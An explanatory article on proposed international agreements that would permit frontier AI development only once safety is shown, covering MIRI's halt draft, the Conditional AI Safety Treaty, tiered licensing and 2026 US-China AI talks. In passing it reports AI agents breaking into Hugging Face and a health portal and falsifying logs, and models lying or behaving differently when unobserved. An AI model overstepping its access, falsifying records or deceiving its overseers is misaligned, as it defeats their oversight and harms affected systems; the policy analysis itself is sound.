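# International agreements that permit AI development once safety is demonstrated

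## What is a safety-conditional AI agreement, and does one exist?

A safety-conditional AI agreement is a proposed type of agreement between states to stop or restrict AI development past a set level, with an exception for developers that have shown their systems are safe. The clause that allows this exception is the safety condition. Research groups have published draft treaties based on this idea, but no government appears to have signed one.

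A safety-conditional AI agreement would work like drug approval, where a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted its evidence. Few people consider that rule a ban on medicine. But rival states have no regulator with authority over both of them, and there is no test for advanced AI that both would accept as proof of safety. Most of the debate about these agreements comes from these two problems.

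### What such an agreement would restrict

The proposals aim at frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general ability reached at the time. This year's frontier model will therefore be an ordinary one in a year or two. Developers train a model by using a computer program to repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well on its training data and tasks. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards.

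Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications). Suppose 10,000 chips each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds. The run uses $10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 8.6 \times 10^6 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A treaty with a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would not cover this run unless the developer kept the same chips going for another sixteen days.

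A model is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Most of the difficulty comes from unobserved behavior, because a model could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. Alignment is also only part of safety. A well-aligned model might still help a hacker, who is also a user, so a safety condition usually has to cover misuse as well.

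### The four parts

Any agreement of this kind needs a trigger, a restriction, a safety condition and a judge.

The trigger determines which models the rules cover. It can be a compute threshold, such as the $10^{26}$ FLOP in the example, or a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, and an outsider can estimate the amount from chips and electricity. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, models trained with the same compute become more capable. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the dangers people fear, but nobody can tell in advance whether a model will cross it. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, made this point at a forum in Hong Kong, warning that the companies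 building leading models may not know beforehand when one will cross the limits set for it. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays his warning from the South China Morning Post.

The restriction is what applies above the trigger. It might halt training or only prohibit deployment (releasing the model or putting it to use). The choice matters because a rule against deployment still allows the developer to finish the model, after which a thief can copy the weights and the developer can use the model internally.

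The safety condition is what someone has to show before the restriction lifts. Drafters can make it precise, such as a list of tests with pass marks, or loose, such as a finding that experts consider the system safe. When the condition is met, the developer gets a permit to train or deploy. A restriction that is permanent or simply expires on a set date has no safety condition.

Someone then has to judge whether the evidence meets the condition. The judge could be the developer, its home government, an international body, or the other parties by vote. Without a judge, each state interprets the clause for itself, and states that distrust each other will interpret it differently.

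### Beside a ban, and beside no limit

Two simpler designs compete with this one, and both have supporters in office. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. President Trump is near the other end. In the same report, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and calls the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that need watching. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount", but he would accept limits on systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals.

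A flat ban is the easiest agreement to inspect, because inspectors only need to find out whether a large training run is happening, not what the resulting model is like. But it gives up the benefits of safe models and creates a constant temptation to cheat, which probably grows as chips get cheaper. Having no limit avoids inspections and diplomacy but leaves each state exposed to the other's mistakes. A conditional agreement tries to keep the benefits of safe models while stopping unsafe ones. It also gives developers a reason to work on safety, since they must demonstrate it to get a permit. These advantages depend on the judge's ability to tell safe models from unsafe ones.

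The value of a safety condition depends on how well the judge separates safe models from unsafe ones. Let $p$ be the probability that a given model is safe, $B$ the benefit of allowing a safe model, and $H$ the harm from an unsafe one. If a ban is worth zero, having no limit is worth $pB - (1-p)H$. Under a safety condition, the judge passes a share $s$ of safe models and a share $u$ of unsafe ones, so the agreement is worth $psB - (1-p)uH$.

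Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe ($p = 0.9$), a safe model brings a benefit of $B = 1$, and an unsafe one does harm of $H = 20$. Having no limit is then worth $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$, so a ban, worth 0, is better. An agreement whose judge passes 80% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones is worth $0.72 - 0.2 = 0.52$, which is better than either. If the judge also passes 80% of unsafe models, the value falls to $-0.88$, which is worse than a ban. Whenever the judge passes the same share of safe models ($s$) as of unsafe ones ($u$), the agreement is worth $s$ times as much as having no limit, so either a ban or no limit does at least as well. In this example, a judge who passes 80% of safe models must stop more than 64% of unsafe ones for the agreement to improve on a ban.

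Real negotiators have none of these figures, and the calculation leaves out cheating and whatever a rival does in the meantime. But it does show that a safety condition is worth having only to the extent that somebody can check whether it has been met.

### Why a government cares about a rival's model

States do not usually worry about whether a competitor's products work, but they have reason to with AI because a failure in one country can affect others. According to a separate VOA report on the US-China talks, both governments worry that an autonomous system could set off a cyberattack, disrupt critical infrastructure or start a crisis that neither side intended.

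In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs of what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche considered what such a breach could mean between the United States and China in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in a passage that appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If agents from one country got into the other's sensitive systems, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

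A government may also fear deliberate misuse of a rival's models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, and concludes that American laboratories must keep their lead. This fear can push a state towards an agreement or away from one, and it has mostly pushed Washington away. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The United States imposed this restriction on compute unilaterally, and showing that a model is safe does not lift it.

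### Where things stand in December 2026

No safety-conditional AI agreement appears to be in force. The closest agreement to one between the two leading AI powers dates from September 2026 and imposes no restrictions.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI at the eighth round of their economic consultations, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit, the White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September. It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The fact sheet also announced a bilateral communication channel for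 incidents.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account, in the passages published by The Straits Times, matches this almost clause for clause. It includes a "China-US AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, a next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The visible difference is that the ministry's text keeps "AI", while the White House says both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's summary of the leaders' talks went a little further in tone, with Xi proposing that the two countries jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

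Neither text requires anyone to stop or delay anything. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, opposed moving toward such a requirement, writing after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Even the channel lacks basic definitions. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what notice each side would owe the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably staff the channel with technical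 people. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

Some on the Chinese side wanted the November talks to settle such questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda based on conversations with people close to the talks. It proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. A shared grading of that sort could one day serve as the trigger in a real agreement, since both sides would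 at least be judging by the same standard.

Bessent described a different aim in early November, one closer to a safety condition. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging test methods is still far from making a release depend on them. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system.

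Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always stays under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, only a pledge in the Chinese summary of greater cooperation on AI. The one concrete item came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

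It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met again in November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from shortly after the summit, said both governments had confirmed a session for the 27th. Other outlets do not seem to have reported the date, and no account of such a session has surfaced. In early December the Free Press Journal, again relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear, and added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Shenzhen summit. The session may have been postponed or held quietly, but the Chinese commerce ministry announced the September round within days, so a productive second round would probably have left some public trace.

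Observers had not expected much more. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might be near the limit of what the US-China relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

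Suppose the politics changed and the two governments signed an agreement that halted development above a compute threshold until a safety condition was met. A Chinese laboratory then announces that its new model is aligned and asks for a permit. American officials could try to verify the claim independently. They could estimate the laboratory's chips and power from outside, but to examine the model they would need something close to access to its weights, and the laboratory would in effect be handing over the model. If they only watched it take tests, they would see how it behaves under observation, which was never much in doubt. Otherwise they would have to rely on the developer's claim or its government's endorsement, and Bessent already calls Chinese models dangerous. Beijing would face the same difficulty with a model from OpenAI.

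## Which treaty proposals would halt development until it is safe?

Two research groups have drafted detailed proposals of this kind. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, developers could continue until testers found a danger, at which point governments would stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods, drafted an agreement that would stop large training runs immediately and let them resume once people know how to build such systems safely. Both plans would have governments stop a model known to be dangerous. They differ over models that nobody can classify as safe or dangerous, which are probably most frontier models given today's tests.

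### Stopping when testers find a danger

The Conditional Treaty grew out of a policy paper that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published in *Science* in 2024. They recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if a frontier model turns out to have a red-line capability, meaning an ability too dangerous to allow. A government that thinks such models are decades away can sign as easily as one that expects them next year, since the promise requires little until somebody finds the capability.

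*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviews the proposals other researchers had made since 2023 and turns the idea into an outline treaty. The outline starts with a compute threshold above which governments would closely oversee development. Other drafts set this threshold anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, but this outline leaves both the level and the method of counting to AI safety institutes, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute that test advanced models. The institutes could later revise the threshold and supplement it with other measures.

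A developer above the threshold would face audits of its models, security and governance. The model audits consist of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, and red-teaming, which is an attempt to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Public bodies would run at least some of these tests with far more access than customers have, up to reading the weights and training the model further. They would also test during development, at intervals the institutes approve, to try to find dangers before training ends.

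Accredited private firms could handle the other audits. Security auditors would check how well the company protects its code, data and weights from theft. Governance auditors would review its procedures for assessing risks and handling emergencies, and try to judge its safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, does something similar when its staff visit nuclear facilities, read documents and interview employees.

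The outline is ambiguous about how the institutes then decide. In one sentence, they "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". In the next, states must pause development if the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable. If the tests are inconclusive, the first standard would hold the model back and the second would let it proceed. The outline states a consequence only for a finding of unacceptable risk, so the more natural reading is that development continues until the institutes find such a risk.

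The institutes could make the proposal stricter by always asking developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. This would shift the burden of proof onto developers, but Scholefield and colleagues leave the request optional. As an example of numerical safety targets in other industries, they cite the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

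Governments would enforce these rules within their own borders, for military models as well as civilian ones. They would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. They would trace chips through customs and sales records, look for data centres using satellite images and electricity data, and inspect sites. An international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion.

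The plan depends on the quality of its tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that these are limited. They quote the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that even a bad result is hard to interpret. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. A pause rule needs tests like that, because a government will hesitate to stop a valuable model on ambiguous evidence.

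Such a treaty also needs institutes that want to find out whether models are safe. An institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from its own country, where it has the access and the security clearances. China had no official institute in early 2025, though five Chinese bodies together did comparable work. If the American institute judges American models and a Chinese body judges Chinese ones, whichever finds a danger first halts its own country's leading laboratory while the rival catches up, which gives both a reason not to look too hard.

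### Stopping first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft treaty articles with commentary. MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the draft for the United States and China, with other countries to join afterwards. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the draft's numbers unchanged.

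Article I bans the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the draft defines as any AI able to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not check a data centre for that ability, but they could count training operations, so the articles presume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

The limits are easiest to picture in terms of the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

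| Compute used in training | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time for 16 H100s to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned | More than 73 days |

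A large company would reach the banned range much sooner, after about 28 hours of training on 10,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second. Many existing models are already past that threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

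The proposal treats a capability threshold as preferable but uses a compute threshold because abilities are so hard to predict. It sets the level low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

The draft also sets a limited safety condition for training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Before a run starts, the developer's government must report it to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and give the agency supervised access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and they check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause the run until it considers continuing safe. The agency can also exempt particular activities, such as medical technology or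 self-driving cars, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

Inspectors can only count operations if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If they could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The agency would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Each country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand, up to 20 times a year.

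The most unusual part of the draft is its restriction on research. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so developers could still advance under a limit on compute alone. The draft therefore covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered small clusters, or improve AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this research and ban some of it. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

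If a country broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty and tried to build ASI, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy its AI hardware.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. They outline a six-stage path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In it, the United States and China first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each country starts tracking its own chips. They then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before major training runs.

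The third stage is for negotiating limits and testing ways to verify them, and the agreement takes effect in the fourth. During the fifth, the world works on the problems that make ASI dangerous, and in the sixth it builds ASI safely. The draft gives no dates for any stage.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 looks like part of the second stage. But the public accounts of their talks include no promise about cyberattacks on infrastructure and no plan to exchange reports or give notice of training runs, so the two governments have probably not reached the first stage.

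### When the tests settle nothing

The choice between these plans depends on how often tests miss a danger and how bad a miss would be. Take again a model with a 90% chance of being safe, which is worth 1 if it is safe and does 20 in harm if it is not. Suppose auditors never stop a safe model but miss a share $u$ of unsafe ones. Letting development continue until they find a danger is worth $0.9 - 0.1 \times 20u = 0.9 - 2u$. A halt is worth 0, ignoring any gains after it ends. The Conditional Treaty is therefore better than a halt if auditors catch more than 55% of unsafe models, which seems possible.

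If the harm is instead 1,000, because an unsafe model might kill everyone, the value becomes $0.9 - 100u$, which is positive only if auditors catch more than 99.1% of unsafe models. Nobody claims that present methods can do this. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, though their 10% refers to AI development as a whole, not to one model. Someone who accepts that figure will find the Conditional Treaty reckless, while someone who thinks the worst case is a bad cyberattack will find MIRI's draft far too restrictive. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but much of it is about $H$, the size of the harm.

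MIRI also has a practical argument against waiting. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and MIRI thinks it is much easier to check whether someone is training a model than to check what an existing one is doing. Testing can also go wrong, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

But the same argument creates a difficulty for MIRI's draft, which lets people keep running existing models. MIRI allowed this because, in August 2025, running the available models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. Models have improved since. If today's models can do a good part of AI research, then by MIRI's reasoning a halt on training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how models are used, which MIRI warns might become impossible.

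### How the MIRI halt would end

None of the draft agreement's fifteen articles specifies an event or finding that would loosen or end the limits. The agreement has unlimited duration, and the United States and China could change it only by consensus. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest what conditions for relaxing the limits "may include" and add that the details remain open to debate.

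| Possible condition for lifting the halt | What the authors specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A strong alignment research field with a record of solving problems | The record should be "years-long" | How many years, which problems count, and on what models |
| Consensus that methods for aligning ASI work | It should be "established" | Whose agreement counts, and how much dissent is tolerable |
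| Controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology | They should be "strong" | Any test of strength |
| A globally monitored AI development project | It should proceed "with due caution" | Who runs it, and what caution requires |

An outsider could tell fairly easily whether a joint project existed, and could look up how long a research field had been at work. Governments would have to argue about whether the other conditions in the table had been met. The consensus condition resembles the demand in a late 2025 public statement against building superintelligence. The paper leaves open whether all four conditions must hold at once, and suggests that world leaders might add others, such as conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

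MIRI's conditions also differ from the usual safety conditions, such as those for drug approval, which a company can meet with its own trials. No laboratory could earn a permit through its own work, however good, because MIRI's conditions concern the state of a whole science and of the world's institutions. A laboratory would therefore have much less reason to spend money on safety evidence.

During the halt, the research record would come from work on models from before the agreement and on small new ones. But MIRI expects much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where humanity could not recover from a failure, so a good record on weak models would be limited evidence about strong ones. It might still be the best evidence available, and the jointly monitored project could be a way to move cautiously to stronger models, but the paper does not explain how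 the record would lead to that project.

### Why the halt would be long

Scher and colleagues expect that solving alignment could take decades. Developers do not write a model's goals by hand, and nobody can predict from its weights what it will do in a new situation. Users can still bypass current models' safeguards, and the models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although developers have worked hard to prevent this. Scher and colleagues take the failure to solve these comparatively easy problems as a sign that the hard ones will not be solved quickly.

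They grant that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially. They argue for planning a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments that had prepared for a long halt could still end it early, whereas an agreement for a short halt might expire before the problem was solved. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that ending a halt early would be easy, when either of the two leading governments could block it for reasons unrelated to alignment. The halt is also meant to buy time for other problems, including misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and the authors think leaders will want at least years to address those.

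The most serious alternative to a long halt is to have AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team working on this, and Anthropic has made it a focus. If it worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems of roughly human ability may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that stronger systems are themselves dangerous. Researchers would also need to know that the systems were either aligned or controlled well enough to produce honest results. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

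### Objections and replies

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued against AI safety treaties in general before either draft appeared. They regard the American lead in AI as a national security asset. They argue that if the United States accepts limits, other countries will use the time to catch up or overtake it, because states cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake.

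MIRI admits that its agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but argues that the lead is not worth having if the race ends in a superintelligence that nobody controls. It also accepts that a halt by the United States alone would achieve little, and estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It therefore insists on verification and on China's participation from the start. These arguments will not persuade readers who doubt that AI could escape control, and McBride and Thierer treat such scenarios as hypothetical.

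Their better argument is that no country is likely to let a rival examine its models closely enough to check that they are aligned. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem, since counting chips and operations reveals much less than examining a model. But inspectors would still see code and data for the medium-sized training runs, and governments would face the full problem when they had to decide whether to end the halt.

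Countries outside the agreement are also a threat, because a single project anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint. In a separate reply to this objection, MIRI relies mainly on the chip supply. American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors in a few plants, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders could hardly make competitive chips, and their existing chips would wear out. Members would share computing power with countries that joined and ban imports of AI services from those that did not.

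MIRI offers the treatment of North Korea and Iran over nuclear weapons as a model for dealing with holdouts. The model is awkward because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built the bomb despite heavy sanctions. They also write that nobody can be allowed to build ASI even once, a standard that nuclear non-proliferation has failed to meet several times.

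MIRI acknowledges that a government could abuse the powers in its proposed agreement, which would concentrate AI hardware in known places, monitor training and track individual researchers. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work could face arrest. MIRI argues that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. It proposes joint international control of the monitoring, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. It also points out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, which shows that such monitoring is possible but does little to reassure anyone worried about abuse.

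A halt would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits. McBride and Thierer expect AI to speed up science and improve health care, public services and economic productivity. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's models and that work on specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. But for as long as the halt lasted, people would go without the benefits of better general-purpose models. Governments unwilling to accept that could try to approve some of those models individually. The exemption clause already leaves some room for this, since it covers any activity that the head of the Technical Body considers safe, unless Washington or Beijing objects.

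## Which proposals would license development in tiers?

A compromise between these two plans is to sort AI models into tiers. Anyone may build a small model without a licence. To build a larger one, a developer must get a licence by presenting evidence of safety. In the top tier, governments either ban development or reserve it for a laboratory that many countries run together. Governments already treat explosives roughly like this: shops sell fireworks, a quarry needs a licence for dynamite, and no company can get a licence for a nuclear bomb.

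The safety condition applies in the licensed tier. MIRI's draft also has a middle tier, where developers need approval for a training plan but do not have to argue that the finished model will be safe.

### Two lines in a treaty

Several of these designs go back to texts written around the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty around two compute thresholds. Governments would not restrict models below the Danger Threshold of $10^{21}$ FLOP. Above it, each government would require developers to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, outside audits, risk assessments and predictions of dangerous abilities. Above the Moratorium Threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP, every government would prohibit anyone, including its own army, from building, using or possessing a model.

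The Danger Threshold is very low. A single H100 chip can reach it in under twelve days, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely write a coherent page, is probably above it. The duty to show safeguards also falls on "any entity developing or using" such a model, which might include a school with a chatbot. However, the treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, and developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the limits would exclude most of the computation in a modern training run, though negotiators would presumably fix that.

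A developer could follow every safeguard on the treaty's list and still build a dangerous model. In *Taking control*, a policy paper from the same autumn, Miotti (2023) proposes going further. Developers would have to give "affirmative evidence of safety", enough to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. They might show that they understand how the model reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. Miotti also cites the US nuclear regulator's goal that a power plant add no more than 0.1% to the cancer risk of people living nearby. He offers the AI criteria only as illustrations, and concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

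Miotti insists on it anyway because he saw the alternative as the "responsible scaling policies" that AI companies had begun to publish. Under these policies, companies test their models for dangerous abilities and keep building until the tests find some. He argues that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, and that when the risk is extinction, waiting until the danger exists is too late. The same objection applies to the Conditional Treaty, although governments would enforce the treaty, whereas companies can drop their own policies.

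Regulators will sometimes license a model that turns out to be dangerous, so both texts add an emergency plan. Governments would practise stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use. In one suggested drill, a government and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The treaty also describes how its cap could end. Governments would negotiate a new international agency, which could lift the Moratorium Threshold once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, so the agency would be judging its own work. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence with no exception and no stated end, so governments would probably also have to amend the treaty before anyone could build them.

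### A laboratory at the top

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international laboratory be the only one in the world allowed to train models above $10^{24}$ FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Below that threshold, they want reporting, monitoring and audits by national governments. *Taking control* adopts the same laboratory and also has it certify the regulators who license everyone else.

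MAGIC would have to meet its own safety condition before it could advance. It would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, the most capable level available at the time. If that worked, it would move slowly to stronger models; otherwise, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Miotti's treaty has no exemption for MAGIC. Each state promises to prohibit development above the cap, so whichever state hosted the laboratory would break the treaty. Miotti probably meant the later negotiations to settle this.

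Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above $10^{23}$ FLOP. The laboratory itself could not go above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) bases its tiers on levels of risk instead of FLOP. Countries would leave low-risk AI alone and license higher-risk AI under common safety standards. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only a joint laboratory could develop or run a system. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could until adequate safety measures existed. A political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a body for settling disputes would run the scheme. A core group of countries could start it, but according to the paper it must eventually cover every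 country.

Miotti and Bilge then worked with Dave Kasten and James Newport on *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI's plan to prevent the creation of superintelligence for 20 years, with national licensing at first and international institutions later. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sorts systems by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. A system strong in only one of these would need little oversight, while one strong in all three would need approval before training and a demanding safety case before release. He also proposes a hard cap on compute.

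| Proposal | What moves a model up a tier | Evidence for a permit | Who gives the permit | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | $10^{21}$ FLOP, then $10^{24}$ | Proof of following safeguards, such as audits and risk assessments | National governments | Banned for everyone until a new agency finds it can build such systems safely |
| MAGIC, as in *Taking control* | A compute line with no number given, then $10^{24}$ FLOP | Affirmative evidence that extinction risk is acceptably low | Regulators that MAGIC certifies | MAGIC only |
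| Bilge's treaty | $10^{23}$ FLOP, then $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | None that would let a company go above $10^{23}$ | Nobody, for companies above $10^{23}$ | Joint laboratory between the two lines, ban above |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Judged level of risk | Compliance with common safety standards | Licensing bodies under international coordination | Joint laboratory, then a ban until safety measures exist |
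| *A Narrow Path* | Compute, as a stand-in for general ability | Justification in advance that the system will lack set dangerous abilities | National regulators, later under an international commission | Superintelligence banned for 20 years, with a joint laboratory for advanced research |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, then $10^{27}$ FLOP in training or $10^{20}$ FLOP per second in use | Safety case | National authorities | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

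The choice of trigger matters most in practice. A risk level has the same weakness as a capability threshold, since somebody must place a model in a tier before it exists, and the developer has an incentive to argue for the lower one. Compute is harder to argue about. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* prefers compute to parameter count (the number of weights in a model) because outsiders can monitor compute more easily. Aguirre's mix of triggers gives a developer more to argue about, but his compute cap still applies if a model is placed in the wrong tier.

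National bodies would issue most of these licences, and they may not want to refuse their own country's leading company. *Taking control* addresses this by having MAGIC certify the regulators, but a certified regulator could still be unwilling to refuse a licence.

### Where existing models would fall

The figures below are approximate estimates of the kind published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training.

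| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under Miotti's treaty | Under Bilge's treaty | Under Aguirre's compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | Licensed | Joint laboratory only | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned | Joint laboratory only | Below |
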